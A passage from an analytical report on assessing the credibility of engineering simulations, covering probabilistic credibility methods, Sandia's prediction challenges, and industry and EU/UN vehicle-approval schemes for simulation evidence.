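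They explain the grades with a straight pipe whose flow has a Reynolds number of 5,000. This number determines whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. Data from a curved pipe fail on relevance, and data from a straight pipe with Reynolds numbers up to 1,000 fail on scaling. An experiment that covers the right range but has a measurement error twice the size of the velocity itself fails on quality. A straight-pipe experiment that covers the right range with an error of 10 per cent passes all three tests.

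The analyst then needs a conditional probability for each combination of grades.

| Relevant | Scaling sufficient | Measurements good | Probability that the data apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.05 |
| No | Either | Either | 0 |

The end points follow from logic, but Lin and Dinh say they assigned the values between them arbitrarily. The order reflects their assumption that poor scaling does more harm than poor measurements. They also provide a scale for beliefs about the evidence itself, with a verbal description for each probability. For instance, 0.1 is for something possible only at the edge of what experts expect, and 0.001 is for something that contradicts well-known facts. Such a scale makes experts' answers easier to compare, although two experts can still choose different descriptions.

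A second table gives the probability that the simulation is adequate. It is 1 if the data apply and the simulation matches them, 0.3 if the data apply but the match is poor, and 0.25 if the match is good but the data do not apply.

Now suppose that a simulation matches relevant, well-measured data from experiments that were too small. The probability that the data apply is 0.2, so the probability that the simulation is adequate is

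0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40

Half of this result comes from the 0.25, the analyst's choice for how far to trust a simulation when the evidence does not apply. Choosing 0.1 would have given 0.28, and choosing 0.5 would have given 0.60. The network removes the need for a rule for combining grades, such as NASA's rule of taking the lowest, but someone has to fill in these tables instead.

### The flooded generator

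Lin and Dinh's case study concerns a flood that enters a building at a nuclear plant and disables a diesel generator. The code Neutrino, which represents water as moving particles, predicted the force of the water on structures. It had done well in two benchmarks, with an error of 3.6 per cent for the peak pressure of a collapsing column of water, and errors of 4.4 and 5.5 per cent for the forces on solid objects moving in water. The conditions of the first benchmark covered those of the flood, but the second experiment was too small to do so. A conventional assessment therefore judged the code adequate on the first benchmark and inadequate on the second.

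The network gave probabilities of 100 and 36 per cent for the two benchmarks. Lin and Dinh weighted them by the quality of each experiment, the importance of its physics and its closeness to the real conditions, which produced weights of 0.73 and 0.27:

0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.36 ≈ 0.83

They then used this 83 per cent to estimate flood damage. They assumed an error of up to 20 per cent if the simulation is adequate and up to 100 per cent if it is not, and weighted the two by the probability of each case. They invented a loss for each level of damage, from nothing to $100. The expected loss came to $50, compared with $71.67 for the conventional assessment, which they treated as a 50 per cent chance of adequacy. They concluded that their method reduced the expected loss by 30 per cent.

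The flood would do the same damage under either assessment. The estimate fell because a higher probability of adequacy reduces the assumed error from 60 to about 34 per cent. Robert Youngblood of Idaho National Laboratory, whose comments Lin and Dinh cite, criticised this mixing as arbitrary and questioned whether the method reduces uncertainty. Lin and Dinh replied that a crude rule is acceptable in a first demonstration and that later evidence can refine it. Their reply justifies the calculation as an exercise, but the 30 per cent saving is not yet reliable.

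Lane, Gorman and colleagues argue in *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method* that qualitative judgement may be enough for well-established uses of reactor software but not for first-of-a-kind designs, where experience is limited. A number would be most useful for these new designs, but experts also know least about what to put in the probability tables for them. *Informing Industry End-Users on the Credibility of Model Predictions for Design Decisions* proposes a numerical Credibility Index for ordinary industrial firms, calculated from the results of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

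### Leaving room for ignorance

In the flood study, the second benchmark lowered the probability of adequacy from 100 to 83 per cent, even though the code had predicted the benchmark's results well. The experiment was too small to provide much information about the flood. That is hardly evidence against the code, but the weighted average lowers the probability for missing support as it would for a bad result.

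Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, avoids this by letting an analyst leave part of the belief unassigned. In the small network, the analyst could give 0.2 to "adequate", nothing to "inadequate" and 0.8 to "don't know". The result is an interval from 0.2, the support the evidence provides, to 1, the most it allows. The troublesome 0.25 is no longer needed. If a second test gives 0.7 to "adequate" and leaves the rest open, Dempster's rule combines the two into

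1 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.76

so a weak but favourable test now raises the support slightly.

This method still requires an expert to choose the 0.2 and the 0.7. The rule also requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, which is doubtful when both come from the same code and the same team. A manager may find an interval from 0.2 to 1 of little help, although it reflects what is known more accurately than 0.40. Athe and Dinh cite an evidential reasoning method that Nair, Walkinshaw and Kelly proposed for safety evidence in 2015, but they use a Bayesian network in their own method.

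Lin and Dinh acknowledge that validation data are usually too scarce to justify one precise probability, so they repeat the calculation with many plausible values to see whether the decision changes.

### Changing the assumptions

The best defence of these methods is that readers can inspect and vary their assumptions. An expert who gives a project a score of 2 for validation may have weighed its tests much as the network does, but nobody else can see the weights. Lin and Dinh varied theirs and found that the relative weight of the two benchmarks mattered most. Changing it within a range of 40 per cent moved the probability of adequacy between 64 and 100 per cent. Treating the scaling grades as unknown lowered that probability to 71 per cent.

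They rated the first benchmark low for experimental quality because they had read its data off published graphs and had no information about measurement error. On their scale for measurement uncertainty, a higher value means better-known errors, so the first benchmark should have received a lower value than the second, but its value in the case study is ten times higher. The printed inputs also do not reproduce the printed weights. With those inputs, the formula gives weights of 0.85 and 0.15 and a probability of about 90 per cent. Exchanging the two uncertainty values gives a probability of 86 per cent.

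The network also counted the measurements in the first benchmark as good. If a stricter reviewer rejected them, the probability for that benchmark, calculated from the small network's tables, would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the overall figure would fall to about 61 per cent.

A reviewer could not have done any of this with only a score of 2, but a reader who sees only "83 per cent" cannot do it either, and may mistake the figure for a measurement. Varying the inputs also cannot reveal a problem that the network leaves out. Lin and Dinh assume that others have verified the code, so a programming error in Neutrino would not change the probability.

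## Whether higher scores mean more accurate predictions

Oberkampf and colleagues warned that it was "not necessarily true" that a project's predictions improve as its maturity scores rise. They often saw users of Sandia's model assume this, as managers tend to when they watch scores rise over several years. They still expected accuracy to generally increase with the scores, though not at the same rate. They offered no data for this, and nobody appears to have published a correlation between a simulation's maturity scores and the error of its later predictions. The evidence consists of arguments in both directions and a few exercises in which several teams predicted the same thing.

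### A higher score for the same prediction

Oberkampf and colleagues illustrate their warning with a project that scores (1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0) on the six elements. The final 0, for uncertainty quantification, means the analysts have run the simulation only with fixed inputs. They then run it many times with different strengths for the welded joints in one component, and find that weld strength has a large effect on the result. This raises the last score from 0 to 1, but the prediction is no more accurate, because the analysts have not improved the equations, the mesh or their central estimate of weld strength.

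The decision maker is still better informed. Suppose the fixed inputs gave a failure load of 100 kilonewtons, and the new runs give 100 on average but less than 80 for one component in twenty. An engineer who needs every component to carry 85 kilonewtons would have approved the design on the earlier result but would now reject it.

The validation element likewise grades how carefully a team has measured its model's error, not how small the error is. Suppose one team compares its model with 40 relevant, well-measured tests and finds the predicted strain 30 per cent too low. Another team makes one rough comparison on a related product and finds a difference of 2 per cent. The first team could score 3, while the second could score 1 at most. The first team's model may well be worse, but its customer knows roughly how much margin to add, while the second team's customer cannot tell whether the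 agreement was luck.

Solution verification requires a small numerical error at its upper levels, but reducing that error does not guarantee a better prediction, because it may have been offsetting another. Suppose a coarse mesh makes a plate too stiff and lowers the predicted strain by 10 per cent, while a faulty material model raises it by about the same amount. The two errors nearly cancel, so the prediction is accurate. Refining the mesh improves the score but leaves the predicted strain about 10 per cent too high. Rider and colleagues suspect that such compensation is common. They think numerical error is usually much larger than analysts acknowledge, and that a lot of calibration makes up for it.

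The scores in the 2007 model are easy to misread as measures of accuracy, because the general definition of every level mentions an assessment of "accuracy" and a reader can overlook the word "assessment".

### Why rigour might reduce error, and why it might not

Careful work can improve predictions indirectly by finding mistakes that people can correct. Rider and colleagues report that verification and validation, when done properly, usually expose numerous problems in a code, model or simulation. In software engineering, higher maturity levels tend to go with fewer defects, according to guidance on software reliability from the engineering society IEEE. The parallel is only partial, because a program without defects can still solve the wrong equations.

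A team that discovers a 30 per cent error also earns its validation score even if it can't afford to improve the physics. In the beryllium study by Hemez and colleagues, for example, the maturity index rose even as new tests exposed existing errors in the model. That fits NASA's premise that rigour makes a result more credible, but it doesn't support the idea that rigour makes it more accurate.

Differences in problem difficulty complicate any comparison between projects. Organisations spend most on checking simulations of dangerous or poorly understood systems, which are often the hardest to predict. In the invented example below, the more rigorous projects have smaller errors on both easy and hard problems.

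| Type of problem | Average error at level 1 | Average error at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% (80 projects) | 3% (20 projects) |
| Hard | 40% (20 projects) | 25% (80 projects) |
| All | 12% | 20.6% |

Across all projects, those at level 2 have much larger errors because most of them tackled hard problems. Anyone who ignored difficulty would conclude that rigour makes predictions less accurate. Differences in funding could just as easily make rigour look more useful than it is. A well-funded programme can afford both the work that earns high scores and the best analysts, so its accurate predictions may have little to do with the activities that the table grades. Giving several teams the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but not in funding or skill.

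### The Mystery Liquid tanks

Sandia gave every team the same problem in its 2014 Verification and Validation Challenge. A fictional company stores a "Mystery Liquid" under pressure in a fleet of tanks. No tank had ever failed, but measurements on one exceeded a specification during routine safety testing. The organisers supplied test data and a computer model. They asked each team to predict the probability of failure at the maximum load, assess the credibility of that prediction and advise the company on replacing the tanks.

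Seven teams responded, according to Hu's *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*. A later talk by Hu, an organiser, lists six answers (*The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, 2015). This report adds the last column of the table, which applies each answer to the fleet of 450 tanks, assuming every tank has the same probability of failure.

| Team | Predicted probability of failure | Expected failures among 450 tanks |
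|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0075, highly uncertain | 3.4 |
| B | 0.0068, highly uncertain | 3.1 |
| C | Between 0 and 0.0034 | 0 to 1.5 |
| D | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, with 99% confidence | Practically none |
| E | 0, with low credibility | None |
| F | No prediction, because the data were too poor | Unknown |

The largest answer is 15 trillion times the smallest one above zero. Some participants would have replaced the tanks, some would have kept them, and others made no decision. Schroeder, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, found significant differences in how the teams approached every activity, from verification to uncertainty quantification.

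Much of the disagreement probably came from gaps in the data. Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, point out that the measurements covered only six tanks, and that the data on the strength of the wall material came from ten places on a single tank. Nobody had measured the stress in a tank wall, which determines whether the wall fails. The supplied model also left out the rounded ends of the tanks and could not represent a wall of varying thickness. Each team had to fill these gaps with assumptions, and the estimated probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to those assumptions.

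Choudhary and colleagues, who include Oberkampf, tried to assume as little as possible. They represented most of what they did not know as ranges of possible values instead of random variation, and accepted that this would make the result more uncertain. Their answer, C in the table, runs from 0 to 0.0034, and they judged the tanks unsafe. The range also includes the answers of teams D and E, so they could not distinguish a safe fleet from one that might lose one or two tanks. Their result did show that the data could not establish safety, which was not apparent from team D's 99 per cent confidence.

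One entry used Sandia's maturity model. Beghini and Hough (2014), in *Surrogate-Based V&V*, replaced most runs of the simulation with surrogates, which are fast approximations fitted to a limited number of runs. They calibrated the model on the coarsest of four meshes and passed the solutions on to the finer ones. Their estimated probability of failure "came out to be 0!?!?!", as their slide puts it. Before giving advice, they went through the six elements:

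- **Geometry:** they could not assess it with the material supplied.
- **Physics:** its fidelity was low by definition.
- **Code verification:** the code crashed at some liquid levels, where a formula required the arccosine of an impossible value.
- **Solution verification:** they understood how results on the four meshes were related.
- **Validation:** they had not spent enough time on it.
- **Uncertainty quantification:** it was incomplete and left out the error of the surrogates.

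Beghini and Hough concluded that the model was not credible enough to support a decision, and wanted to use the list of gaps to request resources. The maturity model was useful here because a company that received only the probability of 0 might have kept its tanks, while the review of the elements showed how little evidence supported that number. But this example does not show whether a project with better scores would have predicted more accurately, because Beghini and Hough gave no numerical scores and Hu lists none for the other teams.

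In principle, the organisers could have checked the answers. In *Proposal for FY14 V&V Challenge Workshop*, Weirs, Carnes and colleagues (2013) planned to generate all the data from a hidden "truth" model, which might also yield a true probability of failure. Hu gives no such figure and says there is no "right" answer. Outside assessors could still score the five published entries and compare them with the truth model, although five results would prove little.

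The tanks' safety record cannot settle the question either. If all 450 tanks had carried the maximum load and failed independently of each other, the chance that none had failed would be about 3 per cent under team A's answer and about 22 per cent under the upper end of team C's range. But the teams did not know how the company had used the tanks, so the absence of failures might mean only that few tanks had ever carried that load.

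### Blind predictions of fracture

In the Sandia Fracture Challenges, prediction errors can be measured because experimenters break real metal parts. Each team receives data on the material and the shape of the part, and commits to its predictions before seeing the results. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, by Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, describes the first three challenges, and Kramer's *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* describes the next.

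| Challenge | Test | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2012) | Slow tearing of a steel plate with a slot and holes | 13 | The real plates cracked along two different paths |
| Second (2014) | Tearing of a titanium sheet at two speeds | 14 | Better agreement on load and displacement; few teams gave uncertainty bounds |
| Third (2017) | Stretching of a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities | 21 | All predicted the crack path; two predicted a typical load curve within the experimental bounds |
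| Fourth | Puncture of an aluminium structure | 5, all from Sandia | Critical speeds varied widely but had the right order of magnitude; all underestimated the damage |

In the third challenge, accuracy depended greatly on what the teams had to predict. All of them correctly predicted where the bar would crack, but in a preliminary analysis only teams B and Q predicted a typical curve of load against displacement that stayed within the experimental bounds. This test was demanding because the bounds ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the measurements, so at any point about 40 per cent of the real bars would lie outside them. Predictions of surface strain tended to be too high early on and too low near failure.

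Careful methods seem to have helped. Karlson, Alleman and colleagues (2019), in *Sandia Fracture Challenge 3*, explain that team Q rigorously calibrated its material model and assessed uncertainty statistically in several ways. Teams with experience of earlier challenges also improved the most. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* reports that predictions of overall deformation and failure were better than in the earlier rounds, and attributes the improvement to more mature models and the adoption of best practices.

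None of this isolates the effect of rigour. Looking at team Q's methods after it did well does not show how many equally careful teams did badly. The teams in the third challenge also had far more data than those in the first, including scans of the actual bars, and faced a different problem. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019) stress in *The third Sandia fracture challenge* that, unlike a controlled study, the challenges do not vary one part of the method at a time. Seven of the 21 predictions came from a class at the University of Utah whose teams shared some information, so there were fewer than 21 independent results. The challenges did not grade the teams' maturity, so nobody can calculate a correlation between maturity and accuracy from the published errors.

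Clerical errors may provide the strongest evidence for an indirect link between higher scores and accuracy. After the third challenge, Kramer and colleagues found several such errors in the predictions, and some teams had clearly misunderstood the questions. The independent check of inputs and outputs at Sandia's level 2 should catch at least some clerical errors, and correcting them would make the predictions more accurate without any improvement in the physics.

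The first challenge also showed that a prediction can seem wrong because of the experiment. The teams worked from drawings, but the holes in some plates were outside the permitted tolerance, and those plates tended to crack along a different path. A team could therefore have correctly simulated the plate as drawn and still missed the path observed in a test. For the second challenge, the organisers supplied measurements of the actual specimens.

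### Credibility charts and prediction error

Szabó, whose company develops simulation software, thinks standards bodies have paid too much attention to process, and criticizes standards from both ASME and NASA. NASA's current standard recommends showing scores from 0 to 4 on spider charts. Szabó writes that such charts "do not quantify decision-specific prediction errors" and that complying with the standards can create an illusion of trustworthiness.

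Szabó gives the example of an officer in a war zone who must decide whether to destroy a damaged helicopter or have it flown 250 miles for repair. The officer needs to know the probability of a catastrophic failure on that flight, and a validation score of 3 cannot replace that probability. Another example is a spacecraft whose designers need to know every safety margin to within 3 per cent. Szabó wants analysts to estimate the numerical error in each margin from a converging series of solutions.

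The criticism is correct about the charts, but it matters less when decision makers also receive an estimate of the uncertainty, as NASA intended. The pilot of the damaged helicopter still has no record of past errors to consult, because nobody has flown that helicopter with that damage. Szabó would trust a model only within its "domain of calibration", the range of conditions that its assumptions and experimental data support. Deciding whether the damaged helicopter falls within that range is partly a judgement about evidence, which the scales are meant to record.

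Hall and Turner (2025), who assess simulations for the US Navy, argue in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* that accuracy is "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for credibility. They add that a simulation must represent everything that matters to its intended use in enough detail, and must have the documentation and support that people need to use it correctly. Past accuracy doesn't guarantee that a simulation meets either criterion. For example, a missile simulator might reproduce every recorded test but leave out an effect that becomes important at longer range. Operators trained on it might then fire at targets they cannot reach, or hold fire when they could have hit.

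Hall and Turner agree with Szabó that accuracy is essential. Their method requires a simulation's output to be accurate enough for the intended use, whereas Sandia's model leaves that judgement for later. A manager who has the Sandia scores therefore still needs the measured errors, and to interpret those errors must also know how closely the tests resembled the situation the decision concerns.

### A study that could decide the matter

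A proper test would fix the maturity scores before the experiments. Each team would submit its prediction, with uncertainty bounds, and its supporting evidence, and assessors outside the teams would score the evidence. If they scored it after the experiments, a team that had predicted well might receive more generous scores for its methods.

If higher scores go with smaller errors, the correlation between score and error will be negative. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation with a true size of 0.5, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the study would need roughly

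n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / 0.549]² ≈ 29

predictions. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent, and 0.549 is ½ ln(1.5/0.5), a standard transformation of the correlation. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores and so suits an ordinal scale, needs one or two more, so 30 is a reasonable target. The third Fracture Challenge, with 21 predictions, would have had about a 64 per cent chance of detecting such a link even if all its teams had been independent. A weaker correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 predictions.

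These numbers hold only if assessors score consistently. If only 60 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between projects, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.39, and the study would need about 50 predictions. Two groups of assessors should therefore score every project independently, which would also show how closely assessors agree, a measure that Sandia's 2013 trial lacked. The teams would also have to differ widely in rigour, because a study in which every team scored between 1 and 2 could easily miss a real effect.

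Thirty predictions of a single test would keep the difficulty constant, but the result might apply only to that kind of problem. A better design would give each of several problems to several teams, and rank the errors within each problem before combining the results. It would also record how often the measurements fell inside the teams' uncertainty bounds. In the weld example, better uncertainty analysis left the central prediction unchanged, so any benefit would be in the bounds. Testing each of the six elements separately would raise the number of predictions needed to about 44, because more tests create more chances of a false alarm.

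Even a correlation of 0.5 would mean that scores accounted for only a quarter of the variation in error, and it would not prove that rigour had caused the lower error. To test that, organisers would have to assign the extra work at random. A class like the Utah one would be an easy place to start. An instructor could give every group the same model and deadline, choose half the groups by lot to carry out a mesh study and an independent check of their inputs, and then compare the errors of the two halves.

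## Graded credibility in industry and vehicle regulation, 2018 to 2026

Companies and regulators adopted graded credibility without proof that higher scores go with smaller errors, because they had to decide when a simulation could replace a physical test. For medical devices, ASME's 2018 V&V 40 standard ties the evidence a simulation needs to the risk of a wrong decision. Car suppliers have since published a scheme based on the same principle. European law already allows simulations as evidence in the approval of driverless vehicles.

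### Levels named after a purpose

Bosch, ZF and UNITY wrote the car suppliers' scheme for prostep ivip, a Germany-based association of manufacturers, software companies and researchers. The scheme appears in *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), which says that managers often order physical tests to repeat what a good simulation has already shown. In one case, engineers had simulated an overload on a steering system, but the company tested the system anyway because the simulation report did not state whether the design met its requirements. The paper concludes that acceptance depends less on a simulation's technical quality than on its perceived credibility. One case is weak evidence for this, and a manager may have good reason to want a physical test of a car's steering.

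The scheme has four levels, each named after what the simulation is for.

| Level | Purpose | What the results must support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Trend behaviour | Comparing early design ideas | A choice between basic alternatives, often qualitative |
| 2 Quantitative predictions | Setting the main design parameters before the first prototype | A reasonable expectation that the prototype will pass its tests |
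| 3 Design evaluation | Reducing the number of physical tests | Reliable predictions, with statistical validation over the main working range |
| 4 Virtual product verification and validation | Replacing physical tests of a requirement | Predictions over the full working range, including the effects of the most relevant uncertainties |

Each level sets minimum requirements for process maturity, verification, and validation with uncertainty quantification. The white paper leaves a fourth factor, the qualifications of the people involved, to each company. That factor had caused resentment at NASA.

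On this scale, a level 3 model is by definition good enough for design evaluation, so the level includes a judgement of adequacy, which Oberkampf and colleagues left out of Sandia's levels. Managers get something close to a pass or fail result from a physical test, but a manager who sees only the level cannot tell how large the model's error is or how much margin the design has left.

### How criticality affects the level

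A company using the scheme first analyses what could go wrong with the product, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. It then decides how much risk to accept and how the simulation will help control the rest. For example, a simulation that will supplement physical tests of the finished product needs level 3. Criticality therefore affects the level mainly by influencing what the company is willing to use the simulation for.

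It also affects the amount of work within a level. prostep ivip compares two simulations of breaking strength, one of a steering rod and one of a windscreen wiper arm. A broken steering rod can kill people, whereas a simple monitoring function can usually detect an overloaded wiper. Both simulations serve design evaluation, so both need level 3 and have the same written requirements. But the rod needs a far more extensive verification and validation plan and much more detailed load studies.

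This flexibility saves effort on wipers, but it makes levels harder to compare between companies, which is one of the scheme's main aims. A carmaker that receives a level 3 model from a supplier also needs to know which decision the supplier had in mind, because the supplier may have gathered only as much evidence as a wiper requires.

Another example is choosing a small electric motor for a car window. A wrong choice would lose about €20,000 and three weeks. The white paper derives level 2 directly from that loss, although the engineers need only a qualitative answer about whether the motor reaches its speed in time. It then treats the requirements as met because this type of simulation is "proven and well established". This argument relies on past use, as does the "use history" factor on NASA's original scale. It may be adequate for a €20,000 risk, but it shows that an assessor can easily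 award a level without examining any evidence.

Bosch and ZF apply the idea differently. Bosch does not yet assign an overall level but plans to. Its engineers consider 15 activities, such as estimating the error from the mesh or checking that test samples were representative, and grade each relevant one from a to d. Grade a means "nothing done here", which avoids the confusion over zeros that frustrated Sandia's B61 team. For each activity, the engineers then ask what could go wrong with the decision if the work stays at its present grade. A chart shows accepted risks in green, unacceptable ones in red and unassessed ones in black, and the decision maker makes the final decision.

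At ZF, a simulation engineer assesses a model, often once for a whole class of models, and a board of test, simulation and product experts checks the assessment before anyone can use the model to release a product. ZF has found that one physical test can reveal several kinds of failure, while a simulation usually predicts only one, so replacing a test may take several models, some of which feed into others. ZF also allows engineers to validate a model against another validated simulation instead of an experiment. Pilch's warning about comparing one code with another also applies to this practice.

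### The current NASA standard and the NAFEMS assessment

NASA's current standard, NASA-STD-7009B of 2024, deals with reuse by assessing a simulation's capability separately from the results of a particular study. This is useful because a well-validated model can still give a poor answer from bad inputs. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, the capability assessment covers data traceability, verification, validation, technical review, and product and process management. Engineers have to review the requirements again whenever they modify the model, so the standard best suits simulations with serious consequences.

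NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, has a framework for grading whole organisations. The framework, described in *Engineering Simulation Maturity Assessment*, divides a company's simulation work into seven components and rates each from 0 to 4, using ten criteria per component. Staff who know the product and the simulations answer a questionnaire and supply example documents and data. A project leader follows up with discussions, judges each criterion and compares the ratings with agreed targets.

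This resembles a software capability appraisal more than a Sandia assessment. It can help a company decide where to invest, and NAFEMS clearly distinguishes it from scales for a single use. The three schemes grade different things:

| Scheme | What it grades | What the grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| prostep ivip | A simulation's fitness for a type of purpose | How demanding the particular decision was |
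| NASA-STD-7009B | A simulation's capability and, separately, its results | Whether the results are good enough to act on |
| NAFEMS | An organisation's simulation work as a whole | The quality of any one simulation |

### Simulation in European vehicle approval

A manager who doubts a simulation's grade can ask for more tests, but when a regulator accepts a simulation, people outside the company bear the risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, follow a fixed route or park themselves. Manufacturers may support their case with a simulation toolchain, a set of linked programs that typically represent the road, other traffic, and the car's sensors and motion. Simulation is attractive because many dangerous situations are too rare to wait for on the road.

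The manufacturer has to write a "simulation handbook" covering five factors.

| Factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Management | A record of every release, and a stored copy of each version that produced data for approval |
| Experience and expertise | Training and competence of the people who validate the toolchain and those who use it |
| Analysis and description | Purpose, assumptions, limitations, sources of uncertainty and criticality |
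| Data and input pedigree | Origin, quality and coverage of the data, and the method of calibration |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | Code tests, numerical errors, sensitivity, comparison with reality and the expected spread of results |

Much of this resembles a Sandia assessment. Manufacturers must estimate numerical errors, identify the inputs that matter most, aim to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, and add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty in the results. Whether a model needs a full assessment depends on its criticality, which is based on the consequences for human safety and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some models clearly need a full assessment, some are exempt, and the assessor decides on those in between.

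The national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain. The rules are less clear about how far it may question the expertise of the manufacturer's staff. On this, the authority "may not substitute its judgment" "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this means the authority must judge for itself. The usual legal phrase, "for that of the manufacturer", would bar it from overriding the manufacturer's judgment. That reading better fits the preceding sentence in the rules, which bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration of competence.

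### A judgement without a score

The regulation defines no levels of quality, although the European Commission describes the assessment as comparing the level obtained for each factor with the level required to decide whether the simulation is credible. In practice, the authority makes a judgement, which results in an "envelope" of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the toolchain. An envelope is more useful to a regulator than a numerical score because it shows the limits within which the simulation's results count as evidence.

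The manufacturer also proposes how closely the simulation must match reality and justifies that tolerance to the authority. This has the same weakness as NASA's validation scores, for which each project set its own criteria. The rules are stricter for physical tests of automated parking, where the authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The rules also require validation scenarios that are sufficient for the toolchain to perform the same way in other scenarios, which no set of tests can guarantee.

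The framework's text evidently needed interpretation. Siemens, which sells simulation software, reports that from October 2022 it worked with the Dutch vehicle authority and the Commission's Joint Research Centre on how to apply it. They applied every step to automated parking and wrote a handbook for manufacturers. The exercise would have been more informative if two authorities had separately assessed the same toolchain.

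These rules now matter for more vehicles. The EU had limited approvals under a small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated parking at up to 30 kilometres per hour. It added performance requirements and tests for parking but left the rules on simulation credibility unchanged.

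### The United Nations rules in late 2026

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules comprise a UN Regulation, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement that accommodates countries with different certification systems, such as the United States. The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, was still a draft in December. According to a United Nations notice (2026), members have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

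Both texts rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) add that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Simulation is one piece of evidence in the safety case, and its credibility is again a matter of judgement.

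A proposal of 10 June, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. Assessors also run tests to confirm the claims in the safety case. The Commission has explained, in a note listed in the same source, that these tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If an assessor used the manufacturer's own toolchain, such a test could expose a fault in the driving software but not an error in the simulation, because the same error would affect both sets of results.

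Regulators have not agreed on credibility levels for virtual tests more generally. UN rules on automatic emergency braking already allow virtual tests in place of physical ones, and some countries want to allow them under many other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, most participants wanted to build on the automated driving regulation, but they still had to agree on credibility levels, safety margins and the skills auditors need. A later GlobalAutoRegs report lists the first two as unresolved, along with the qualifications authorities should have. Participants suggested meeting again in January. Until regulators agree, one authority could accept a toolchain that another would reject, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient decision would also count abroad.

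### Evidence from the people being assessed

Romain Barbedienne of the French research institute IRT SystemX and colleagues from Renault, Stellantis and other companies published *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* in June 2026. The paper examines five schemes: NASA's standard, Sandia's model, the EU regulation, an earlier prostep ivip framework and a questionnaire from IRT SystemX itself. One of its two main criticisms is that the schemes rely largely on what the simulation's makers report about their own work.

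The problem is worst when a supplier delivers the model. Suppliers often provide a compiled file that a carmaker can connect to its other models. This protects the supplier's know-how but prevents the carmaker from checking the equations, the mesh or the calibration. The carmaker has to rely on documentation written by the supplier, which has an interest in selling the model.

The criticism is fair but somewhat too broad. Sandia's level 3 requires independent analysts to reproduce important runs, ZF has its board, and European authorities may test the toolchain themselves. But these checks vary greatly in strength. Reviewing a report can reveal a missing mesh study, but only a new calculation or experiment can show that the reported numbers are wrong. A customer with a compiled model could at least run it on test cases the supplier has not seen.

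### Credible parts in an unreliable whole

The other criticism is that a simulation assembled from credible submodels is not necessarily credible. Engineers who scored the Webb telescope's simulations had already run into this problem. IRT SystemX's questionnaire bases its minimum scores partly on whether a model will join a larger simulation, but Barbedienne and colleagues find that none of the five schemes, including this one, has a systematic way to assess the assembled simulation.

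For example, suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second detects a pedestrian and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. The manufacturer needs to predict the stopping distance to within 1.5 metres, and accepts any submodel that contributes an error of less than 1 metre.

| Submodel | Error | Effect on stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detection 0.05 seconds later than predicted | 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 m |
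| Control software | Response 0.05 seconds later than predicted | 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 m |
| Brakes | Deceleration 5% weaker than predicted | 15² / (2 × 7.125) − 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 0.79 m |
| Whole chain | All three together | 2.29 m |

All three submodels pass, but the car stops 2.29 metres further on than predicted, well outside the tolerance. Errors do not always add up this way. If the three figures were typical errors that varied independently, they would partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be

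√(0.75² + 0.75² + 0.79²) ≈ 1.32 m

which is within 1.5 metres, though a particular error could still exceed it. The assembly's credibility therefore depends on whether the errors share a cause, which no separate assessment of the submodels would show. If the teams all collected their data in dry weather, rain could delay detection and weaken the brakes at the same time.

Connecting models can also magnify an error. ZF gives the example of a stress calculation that feeds into a model of metal fatigue. If a shaft's life falls with the fifth power of the stress, a stress 5 per cent higher than predicted shortens its life by 22 per cent. A stress model with a 5 per cent error might get a good rating, but the fatigue prediction could still be useless.

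### Finding the submodels that matter

Barbedienne and colleagues look for ways to measure how strongly each submodel affects the result, so that engineers can concentrate on the evidence for the influential ones. They do not try to calculate the assembly's credibility from the scores of its parts. The run counts in the table below are calculated for a simulation with 20 uncertain parameters, using 10 repeats for the Morris method and 1,000 samples for Sobol indices.

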